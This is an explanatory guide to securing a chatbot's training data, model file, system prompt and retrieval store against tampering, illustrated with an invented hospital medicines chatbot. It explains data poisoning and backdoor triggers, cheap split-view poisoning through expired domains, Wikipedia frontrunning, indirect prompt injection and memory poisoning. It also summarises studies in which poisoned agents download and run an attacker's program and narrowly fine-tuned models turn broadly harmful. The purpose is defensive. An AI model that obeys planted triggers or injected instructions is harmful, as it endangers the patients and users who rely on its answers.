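# Securing the data, devices and systems behind a chatbot against tampering

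## What can be tampered with in a chatbot, and by whom

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary written language. Most current chatbots are built around a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces a probable continuation. What a user reads also depends on the operator's instructions, the documents that the software looks up, notes from earlier conversations and the machines that do the arithmetic. Someone can alter any of these parts. Protecting a chatbot against tampering means preventing unauthorised changes to them, or at least detecting the changes before they do harm. This work falls to the provider, which makes the model available, and the deployer, which offers users a chatbot built on it.

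The worked examples use an invented hospital that offers patients and staff a chatbot for questions about medicines. The hospital downloaded an open-weight model, whose provider publishes its 8 billion weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to use. It trained the model further on 20,000 records, each containing a question and a pharmacist-approved answer. The chatbot also searches 5,000 patient leaflets. Everything runs on two servers rented from a cloud company. The servers have graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic.

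### The parts, and what a change to each would do

A provider starts with pretraining, in which software adjusts the model's numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate of 11 trillion fragments for a model with 520 billion weights. To get that much text, providers gather it from all over the web, where strangers can write. Data poisoning is the planting or altering of training data to change what a model does. It can cause a plain error, such as a wrong answer about one drug, or create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoored medicines chatbot might give correct doses in every test but a dangerous one whenever the question contained a certain odd phrase. NIST thinks such attacks may be practical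 because experimenters have needed only a relatively small part of the training data.

Fine-tuning, the next stage, is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Providers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, and the hospital also did its own fine-tuning. The hospital's 20,000 records all concern medicines, so an altered record bears directly on the answers that matter. The damage is also expensive to undo. *Securing generative AI*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that a deployer cannot delete a single record from a fine-tuned model and has to correct the data and repeat the training.

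Training produces a model file, which is about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each. An attacker can replace the chatbot by replacing this file. In a subtler attack, which NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker edits the weights to add a backdoor without touching the training data.

Serving software loads the model file, assembles the text that goes into the model and sends back the output. An intruder who altered this software could change the model's input or output, so the hospital's patients could get wrong answers even if the model file were intact.

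The assembled text includes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the software gives to the model with every conversation. The hospital's system prompt might tell the model not to give a children's dose without naming the leaflet it came from. If someone deletes that line, the chatbot may give the next patient a dose without naming its source, even though nobody has retrained the model or changed its file.

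Another part comes from the retrieval store, the collection of documents that a chatbot searches for material to use in its answer. Altering the maximum dose in one of the 5,000 leaflets would change the answer for everybody who asked about that medicine. NIST traces many weaknesses of these systems to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. A sentence planted in a leaflet can therefore also work as a command, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

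Some chatbots also store notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. A false note that a patient has no allergies could distort every later answer to that patient. Anyone with full control of the server that runs the chatbot can change any other part of it. Malicious software on the user's device could display a different answer from the one the hospital sent.

*Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) uses a different list, with seven components. It includes testing data but has no separate entry for system prompts or retrieval stores. Testing data belongs on the list because someone who can edit the hospital's test questions can hide a change made anywhere else.

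### Integrity, accuracy and confidentiality

Integrity means that nobody has changed data or a system without authorisation. It is easily confused with accuracy, which means that the answers are correct, and confidentiality, which means that nobody has disclosed information to people who should not have it. NIST defines integrity violations more broadly, to include any attack that makes a system produce what the attacker wants, even if no files change. The narrower definition has the advantage that a computer can check whether it is met.

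The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the code. The hospital can record each leaflet's hash on arrival and check the leaflet against it later, but the comparison won't reveal tampering if an intruder replaces both the leaflet and the recorded hash. A digital signature reduces this risk. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can then check who approved the file and that it has not changed since. Neither tool shows whether the contents are true.

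In a British case from May 2026, an approved medicine leaflet was wrong although nobody had tampered with it. The *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2026) from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, reports that the company Milpharm found an error in its own leaflet for loperamide tablets that dissolve on the tongue. The leaflet included an instruction to swallow them whole with water. It also omitted a rare side effect, a burning or prickling tongue. Had the hospital stored that leaflet, the hash would have matched, Milpharm's signature would have verified, and the chatbot could have repeated the mistake with a proper reference. Milpharm had no related adverse reactions on record, and the regulator was reassured that the carton carried the right instruction, but a chatbot that searches only leaflets couldn't compare them with the carton.

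Comparing a document with a second official one does not always reveal an error either. The MHRA's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2025) concerns baclofen tablets whose leaflet had no warning of encephalopathy, a reduction in brain function. The previous version of the summary for health professionals lacked the warning too. A hospital that blocked all changes to its stored documents could not correct such an error.

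A chatbot can also give correct answers while being open to tampering by anyone. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own machines, has no built-in authentication, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports, so anyone who can reach its interface over the internet can create, copy or delete models. The same interface can return prompt templates, according to *OllamaDrama* (2026), which also puts confidentiality at risk. By default only programs on the same machine can reach the interface, but many operators change that setting. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the company Censys, found 175,108 distinct reachable hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, according to TechInformed. That count does not measure how many hosts were altered. If the hospital ran its chatbot this way, a stranger could replace the model within hours of the chatbot passing an accuracy test.

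Confidentiality sometimes matters least of the three. The hospital's base model is public, so an attacker gains nothing by copying it but could hurt patients by changing it. Confidentiality matters more for the fine-tuned version if the records used to train it contain patients' details.

### Lasting changes and single conversations

A patient who talks the hospital's chatbot out of its instructions usually affects only that patient's own conversation. The software stores the text of each conversation, or thread, and sends it to the model with every new question, but a new thread starts without that text. MITRE's *Thread*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes planted instructions that persist for the rest of one thread. That may be a long time, because a thread can run over many sessions and newer models accept more text. Several people may also share a thread. In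 a workplace channel that includes a chatbot, one member's message can change what the chatbot later does for the others.

Stored memory persists after a conversation ends, so MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* treats tampering with it as a separate technique. Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a prewritten request, which included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, the researchers identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all of them real businesses, including health services. Microsoft gives no success rate for these attempts. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own Copilot no longer showed the behaviour.

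Changes to the weights, the system prompt or the retrieval store affect every user and last until someone restores the original. A prompt injection from a leaflet planted in the store ends with the conversation in which it happens, but the leaflet remains there, and the search will find it again for the next person who asks a related question.

### Who could make the change

NIST classifies attackers by whether they can control the training data, the model, the outside documents it draws on, or only the questions put to it. Which of these a person can control depends largely on their relationship to the hospital.

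A member of the public can tamper with the pretraining text of the hospital's model by publishing on the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and wrote about it online. Smithsonian Magazine reports that ChatGPT could then suggest it to users who described sore, itchy eyes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), writing with American, British and New Zealand agencies, notes that people can also buy expired web addresses listed in training datasets and put new content there, in some cases for as little as $60. Members of the public cannot reach the fine-tuning records, and they can reach the leaflets only if the hospital automatically copies them from a site that outsiders can edit.

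The hospital's suppliers, who are closer to the chatbot, include the model's provider, the drug companies behind the leaflets, the developers of the serving software and the cloud company. A supplier may be dishonest, or an intruder may have compromised it, and its product can carry a valid signature in either case. NIST cites research in which backdoors in a pretrained model survived a customer's fine-tuning, and other work in which they survived additional safety training, so the hospital cannot count on fine-tuning with its own 20,000 records to remove one. It has more to gain from provenance, the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since.

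Insiders can tamper with data using access they already have. A pharmacist with editing rights might change a leaflet, approve the change and record a new hash, and every check would pass. To guard against this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping a signed log that accepts additions but no deletions, and having each person sign the revisions they make, so that no one person can alter the data without trace.

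Cloud companies often divide one physical computer among several customers and rely on software and hardware to keep them apart. Another customer on the same machine, with no permissions on the chatbot's systems, could exploit a flaw in that separation to read the chatbot's working memory or, with more difficulty, change it. Renting a whole machine avoids sharing it with other customers, but a previous customer may have altered its firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine.

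A state can combine these positions, since it can compel a supplier, recruit an insider and spend years on the work. A hospital's medicines chatbot is probably a minor target itself, and is more likely to be harmed by an attack on a model or program that thousands of others also use. The 31 companies Microsoft identified suggest that a more common attacker is someone promoting a product.

Ordinary security measures offer substantial protection against these people. Sherman finds that access controls, encryption and continuous monitoring could reduce many of the risks to AI data, with the exception of poisoning and backdoors. Those are harder to prevent because the harmful text arrives by a route that the owner opened on purpose.

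### Who controls each part

A deployer's share of the protection depends on how it gets the model. AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes five degrees of ownership, from employees who use a public chatbot to an organisation that trains a model from scratch. Most chatbot deployers fall between these two. Some rent a provider's model and query it over a network, while others, like the hospital, run a copy themselves. The table follows AWS's division of control and extends it to parts that AWS does not treat separately.

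| Part | Deployer rents the model through an interface | Deployer runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Provider | Provider |
| Fine-tuning data | Provider; deployer for any records it adds | Provider for the original rounds; deployer for records it adds |
| Model file | Provider | Deployer, once it has downloaded the file |
| Serving software | Provider for the model; deployer for the application around it | Deployer |
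| System prompt | Deployer, within the provider's own filters | Deployer |
| Retrieval store | Deployer | Deployer |
| Stored memory | Whichever of the two runs the memory feature | Deployer |
| Server | Provider or its cloud company | Deployer; the cloud company for rented hardware |
| User's device | User or user's employer | User or user's employer |

According to AWS, a deployer that hosts the model must verify that the model file comes from a trusted source and that nobody has modified it, and must scan it for vulnerabilities. If the deployer rents the model, the provider is responsible for these checks, and the deployer has to rely on the provider's word or an auditor's report. Microsoft advises organisations to begin with ready-made AI services because these leave the customer least to secure. Microsoft sells such services, but the advice is reasonable for a hospital with few security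 staff.

Microsoft leaves every cloud customer responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access control, whatever the contract. A hospital that switched to a rented model would therefore still have to protect its 5,000 leaflets. A customer that builds on a rented platform or rented machines is also responsible for the choice of model, the prompts and any fine-tuning.

At present, the hospital can hash its model file, sign its leaflets and restrict access to the serving software, and nobody else will do this for it. It cannot directly inspect the text the provider used to pretrain the model, or the cloud company's hardware.

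## Keeping training data unchanged from collection to training

Before the hospital's 20,000 records reach the model, pharmacists write and approve them, someone exports them to a file, and a technician converts the file for the training program. The converted file may then wait on a server for weeks. Anyone who edits a record after the pharmacists approve it changes what the model learns. The hospital can catch such an edit by comparing later versions of the records with the approved version.

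In May 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre explained how to keep training data unchanged from collection to training, in guidance written with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the UK. American readers may know the guidance as CISA's *AI Data Security*.

### The procedure in order

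The agencies arrange their advice by topic. The parts that protect data against alteration come to six steps, which the hospital would carry out in this order:

1. Record the source. For each record, the hospital notes who wrote it, which leaflet or reference book the answer came from, and when. The agencies advise using authoritative sources where possible and logging the path that data takes through the system, so that investigators can trace a bad record to its origin. Someone could also tamper with these notes, so they need the same protection as the answers.
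2. Hash at collection. A program computes a hash of each record on arrival, before anyone cleans or reformats it. A hash computed a week later cannot reveal a change that someone made during that week.
3. Sign each approved version. A senior pharmacist signs the original set, and whoever revises a record signs the revision. The agencies recommend signature methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They also encourage the use of certificate authorities, organisations that vouch for which key belongs to whom.
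4. Store changes in an append-only log. A corrected record becomes a new entry with a note of what changed, and the old entry stays. Each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who rewrites an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The agencies accept that organisations sometimes have to delete old material. If the log holds only hashes and the records sit elsewhere, the hospital can delete a record without damaging the log.
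5. Check again at the start of training. The training program recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed values. In the agencies' version, the program verifies the database's certificate every time a training run opens the database.
6. Stop the run if the check fails. The agencies then call for an audit of the whole database. It would be quicker to drop the record that failed and carry on, but whoever altered that record may also have reached the training server.

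The fifth step is easy to get wrong. If the program checks a file on disk and reads it again an hour later, an intruder has an hour to swap it. The hospital's records are small, perhaps 20 megabytes in all, so the program can load everything into memory, check that copy and train on it. Conversion is another weak point, because the converted file doesn't match the hash of the original. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a protected training process for sound recordings that deals with this by having each stage sign its output before the next stage uses it.

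Newer advice adds a quarantine step at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a revised guide to AI supply chains produced with partners including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, covers how to quarantine and test AI data before using it internally. At the hospital, new records could sit in a folder that the training program cannot read until somebody has approved and signed them.

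### A hash tree for 20,000 records

A single hash of the hospital's whole file would reveal that something had changed but not which record. A list of 20,000 separate hashes would identify the record, but an outside checker would need the whole 640,000-byte list. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, gives the hospital a single short code to sign and still lets it find the altered record.

To build the tree, a program first hashes each of the 20,000 records with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is always 32 bytes long. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 10,000 hashes. The next round leaves 5,000, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. When a round has an odd number of hashes, the program can pair the last one with itself. Reaching the root takes 15 rounds, each of which adds a level to the tree above the record hashes. The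 hospital then signs the root.

The design in *Poisoned Acoustics* computes each sample's hash from its identifier, its label and the hashes of its files. The hospital should likewise compute each record's hash from its number, question, answer and source note. If it hashed only the answers, someone could rewrite the question paired with a correct answer without changing the root.

Suppose that record 7,412 tells patients to leave six hours between doses, and an intruder changes "six" to "two". The edit changes the record's hash and every hash on the path up to and including the root, a total of 16 of the roughly 40,000 hashes in the tree. When the training program rebuilds the tree, its root doesn't match the signed one, so the run stops.

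To find the altered record, the hospital compares the new tree with a stored copy of the old one. Only one of the two hashes directly below the root has changed, so the program follows that one. It repeats this at each level and reaches record 7,412 after 15 steps. A computer could compare all 20,000 hashes almost as easily, but the same search through a billion records would take only 30 steps.

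The tree also lets the hospital prove that one record belongs to the approved set without revealing the others. An auditor who asks about record 7,412 receives the record and 15 hashes, one from each level of the tree, totaling 480 bytes. The auditor hashes the record, combines the result with the first of the 15 hashes, hashes again, and continues up the tree. If the final result equals the signed root, the record was in the set. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) states that proving that one of n records belongs to the set takes about log₂ n hashes.

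Short records need a random number, called a nonce, added before hashing. Otherwise, someone could guess a record's contents, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. This precaution matters for any record that includes a patient's details.

A signed root shows which data the hospital approved, but not that the training program used that data. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* notes the same limitation in its own scheme. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself, records hashes of the dataset and the finished model, and signs the record. Anyone holding the dataset can later check it against the record, but customers have to trust the platform.

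Researchers are trying to remove that need for trust as well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) lists work on public proofs that every step of a training run used only data fixed in advance. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), formal proofs of training take a lot of computation, and some work only for tiny models. It proposes checking a random sample of steps instead, which can also provide evidence that a run did not use a particular piece of data. The hospital runs its own fine-tuning, so it can do without such proofs there. They would be more valuable for the pretraining of its base model, which it cannot observe.

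### Links whose content changes

Many of the largest public datasets are lists of links with captions. Each developer downloads the content separately, because storing and redistributing it would raise problems of cost, privacy and copyright for the maintainers. The download may happen years after the maintainers made the list, and by then a stranger may have bought an expired domain name and replaced the content. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning, since the maintainer and the developer see different things at the same link. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners estimate that controlling enough data for an effective attack would cost roughly $1,000 in many cases. They give a figure of $60 for COYO-700M, a list of some 700 million captioned images.

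Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets made of links to images in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, from two data centres each time, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling, ranked these by images per dollar, and added up how many images a given budget could control. For $1,000, a buyer could control at least 0.1% of COYO-700M, or about 750,000 images. At July 2023 prices, $60 would buy a year's control of 0.01% of the images.

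The researchers tested whether such a small share matters by training an image-recognition model on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, after replacing some images in their own copy. With 1,000 replacements for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model misidentified the chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, the same number of replacements caused a safety filter to flag harmless pictures as unsafe in about 90% of cases. In these tests, the attacker controlled the pictures but not the captions. The results are strong evidence that buying cheap domains is enough to attack an image model. The tests did not measure how much altered text it would take to change a chatbot's answer about a medicine.

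The researchers also tested whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned an error message to every image request, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. New lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000. The researchers searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none. The one suspicious domain in the first belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

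### Edits timed for a snapshot

Volunteers usually reverse malicious edits to Wikipedia, often within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia. In an attack called frontrunning, someone edits a page shortly before the copying program reaches it. The false text can then enter the copy, where it stays after volunteers have corrected the live page.

The agencies report that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Carlini and colleagues calculated this figure without editing any pages. They first tested how well an outsider could predict when the program would copy a given article, and most predictions were right to within about half an hour. They then used 18 months of edit history to measure how quickly volunteers reversed changes, and about 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these results, they estimated that 6.5% of well-timed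 malicious edits would survive into the English snapshot.

That estimate assumes one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again. However, the researchers expected that limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. These measures would be less of an obstacle to an attacker targeting only a few dozen articles on medicines. Smaller editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the team examined, 22 had higher estimates than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

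### What maintainers have fixed

Six of the ten image datasets now come with a SHA-256 hash of every image. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. A developer who uses it to check images against these hashes is safe from split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed the hashes before any attack. But the check is optional. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional because, as the researchers put it, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three datasets released after the study first came out had no hashes.

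Progress on frontrunning is harder to judge. The study suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect an estimated 89.5% of them from a brief malicious edit. It also proposed holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators corrected it. Lengthening the review period from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reversed in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before the study came out.

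Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots for other reasons. The 2025 guidance describes them as twice-monthly, but *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, records a January 2026 decision to drop the mid-month copy. That halves the opportunities for an attack. Wikimedia also introduced a new export process to make delivery more dependable, according to another Phabricator entry, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*. The older export of current articles continues alongside it. The 6.5% estimate therefore describes a process that has partly changed, and a developer should not assume that the changes stop a well-timed edit.

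Until that is clearer, the agencies advise developers to use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. Pages crawled from the open web are even harder to protect, because there is no approved original to compare them with. The agencies suggest relying on agreement between sources for these pages, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it.

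The hospital did not crawl the web for training data, but its base model's provider almost certainly did. The agencies recommend asking a provider to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This certification is a weak assurance because a provider that had never checked its data could sign it honestly. The hospital would learn more from the provider's account of how it filtered the data, together with test results, which the agencies also encourage providers to supply.

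### Sameness, truth and harmless changes

A record that was malicious or mistaken when it arrived, like the faulty loperamide leaflet, will pass every later hash check, so the hospital needs screening to find it. A matching hash also does not show that a record is still up to date. Medical advice changes, and patients' questions come to differ from those in the training set, a problem known as data drift.

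The agencies also recommend content credentials, which have similar limits. These are signed details inside a media file that give its origin, any edits and the tools used to make it. If the hospital trained on photographs of medicine cartons, it could use the credentials to check that a picture came from the manufacturer and see any later edits. The agencies note that credentials alone cannot establish whether the content is true. For plain text that pharmacists type themselves, the signed log already provides the same information.

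Strict hash checks can also discard harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images, with a fresh download from 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million changes were probably harmless, since website owners often resize or recompress images. A developer who required exact matches would still have lost two thirds of the dataset. Some maintainers instead use perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly. These keep more of the data but offer little protection, because an attacker can design a harmful image to produce the expected hash.

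The same problem affects text. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that a trivial difference in wording produces a completely different hash even if the meaning is identical. At the hospital, an export program that changed the invisible characters at the ends of lines would make all 20,000 records fail the hash check. Staff who see false alarms every week will soon start to ignore them. The hospital can avoid such false alarms by converting every record to one fixed format at approval and hashing that version as well as the original.

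Developers can prevent much of the change to data between collection and training by keeping their own copy of what they collected, where cost and copyright allow. A public web archive is not a full substitute, because archived pages can also be altered. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reported that English Wikipedia had deprecated the archiving site archive.today, partly because of altered content.

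### Who holds the keys

An insider with the signing key can defeat every protection described so far. That person can alter record 7,412, rebuild the tree and sign the new root, and the training program will accept it. Stronger cryptography would not prevent this, so the hospital has to divide the work so that nobody can both change a record and approve the change, a practice known as separation of duties.

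| Role | Permitted | Not permitted | What a dishonest holder could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Write and revise records | Approve their own records | Submit a plausible wrong answer that the approver misses |
| Approver | Approve other people's records | Edit records | Approve a bad record that someone else wrote |
| Key holder | Sign approved versions | Edit or approve records | Sign an unapproved version, which the log would expose |
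| Training operator | Start training runs | Edit records or replace the signed root | Switch off the check |
| Log keeper | Add entries to the log | Edit, approve or sign records | Rewrite the log, unless others hold copies |

A small hospital may not have five people to spare, but it should at least separate the author from the approver and keep the log outside the control of the team that runs the training. Even full separation of roles fails if an author and an approver conspire.

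The signing key also needs protection. Anyone who copies it from a shared drive can sign false versions from anywhere. A hardware security module, a device that creates signatures without releasing the key, prevents copying. *AIBoMGen* suggests that each organisation could keep its own key in such a device and register the matching public key with the training platform. Anyone can use the public key to check signatures. But someone allowed to operate the device can still sign a false root, so the hospital should require two people to authorise each signature.

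Another option is to tie signatures to staff accounts. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, describes Sigstore, which checks a signer's identity through a login service and records the signature in a log that others can inspect. A stolen login can then be as damaging as a stolen key, so the accounts need strong protection too.

An outside copy of the root limits what insiders can do afterwards. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests publishing the root in an append-only log. Carlini and colleagues recommend something similar for public datasets, so that a dishonest maintainer could not give different versions to different developers undetected. The hospital could send each signed root to its external auditor on the day of approval. An insider who later rewrote the records, the tree and the log still could not change the auditor's copy.

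The auditor's copies of the roots also help if someone steals the signing key. The hospital would have to withdraw the key and treat every version signed since the earliest possible date of the theft as unapproved until staff had rechecked it. A thief can backdate a signature, but versions whose roots the auditor received before the theft remain safe to use.

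## Screening training data for planted content

Hashes and signatures cannot detect a record that was false from the start, so somebody also has to check the content of the hospital's records. The less planted text it takes to change a model, the more thorough this screening must be, and recent experiments suggest that very little is enough.

### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (fragments of text) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned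 model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier experimenters had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for the largest model. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. A larger model trains on more clean text, which may dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

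A patient who received gibberish would notice at once. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to give a plausible wrong dose. The experiment also ended before fine-tuning. In a related test, the team gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its language from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that varied with how the team had mixed in the poisoned data.

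### Whether later training removes the backdoor

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to finished agents, programs that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put every model through several rounds of clean post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The planted behaviour was issuing a command to download and run an attacker's program.

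The team compared two types of trigger. One was a string of rare symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user's own request might supply. After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the file-path trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare symbols. The chance of success on any single try is lower, but the researchers allowed 32 because a deployed agent serves many users and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

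Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. Without a trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the largest averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the smallest model issued the command in 13.1% of samples, the middle one in 51.9% and the largest in 92.7%. The hospital's base model has 8 billion weights, twice as many as the largest model in the experiment, so whether the trend continues to that size is unknown.

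Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the rare-symbol trigger. At the lowest rate, 0.0005%, the poison came to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount, 420,000 tokens, but here the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of prompts. This behaviour was harder to learn than gibberish and had to survive post-training. The 1.4% figure also comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%. Half a million tokens can therefore leave a backdoor in a finished model, but there is no good evidence yet that so little text can make a complex backdoor reliable. Developers also can't assume they are safe below 250 documents, since nobody has tested most kinds of planted behaviour.

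### False claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants to spread a medical falsehood may not use a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government health agency AHRQ, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives the increase in harmful completions as 4.8% in response to prompts designed to provoke them, which is modest but came from corrupting only one token in 100,000.

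Later training may weaken this kind of poison more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean data, the figures were 54.0% for the poisoned model and 51.3% for the clean one. The larger models lost more of the effect than the smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

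The difference may depend on the kind of behavior the poisoned data trained into the model. Clean fine-tuning data contains many examples of balanced answers, which could counteract a general bias, but it probably contains no examples of what to do when a particular trigger appears. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest that post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting the planted rule. Neither team tested this directly.

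### Poison in the fine-tuning records

The hospital's own exposure comes mostly from its 20,000 fine-tuning records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with varying numbers of poisoned ones. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found that about 50 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000. The planted answers contained no harmful text, so a filter for harmful content would be unlikely to flag them.

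Changing a model's ordinary answers seems to take many more poisoned examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmful answers to real patient notes. The model then recommended vaccines in 20.4% of cases, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. It recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60.2% of cases, compared with 0.5%. The effect grew with the share of poisoned examples, and the researchers concluded that the attack needs a substantial number of them. A few false records among thousands of correct ones would probably not change the hospital chatbot's advice about a common drug. The risk is greater for a rarely mentioned drug, because the dataset may hold only a handful of correct records to outweigh the false ones.

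Bad training records can also change a model's answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful or disturbing answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who found similar effects after training on bad medical advice.

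The same flawed code had no such effect when the user in each example had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. A screener therefore has to read the question and the answer together. The experiment is weaker evidence about small amounts of poisoned data, because all 6,000 examples contained flawed code. It still suggests that the hospital should test its fine-tuned model on subjects other than medicines.

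### Choosing who may contribute

Screening starts with deciding which websites, datasets and people to accept data from. Hu and colleagues recommend using trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Developers of large models also rely on automatic filters to discard the worst of the web text they collect.

Graf and colleagues measured how well such filters stop planted comments. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced comments with planted ones in saved copies, to avoid affecting real sites, and ran the copies through the process used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed rules such as those on length and repetition. The language filter passed 40.4%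 of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left.

Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a comment attempted on a random page reaches the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. They may have overestimated the chance, since some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page doesn't show. They also tested only one filtering process.

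The filters removed most of the planted text, but mainly because they remove most text of any kind. After conversion to plain text, 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed all the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. The filters check whether a page is well-formed English of reasonable quality, so well-written false text can pass them.

Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and flagging comments that appear between one crawl and the next. They did not test these measures. Even a trusted address needs hash checks to guard against split-view poisoning.

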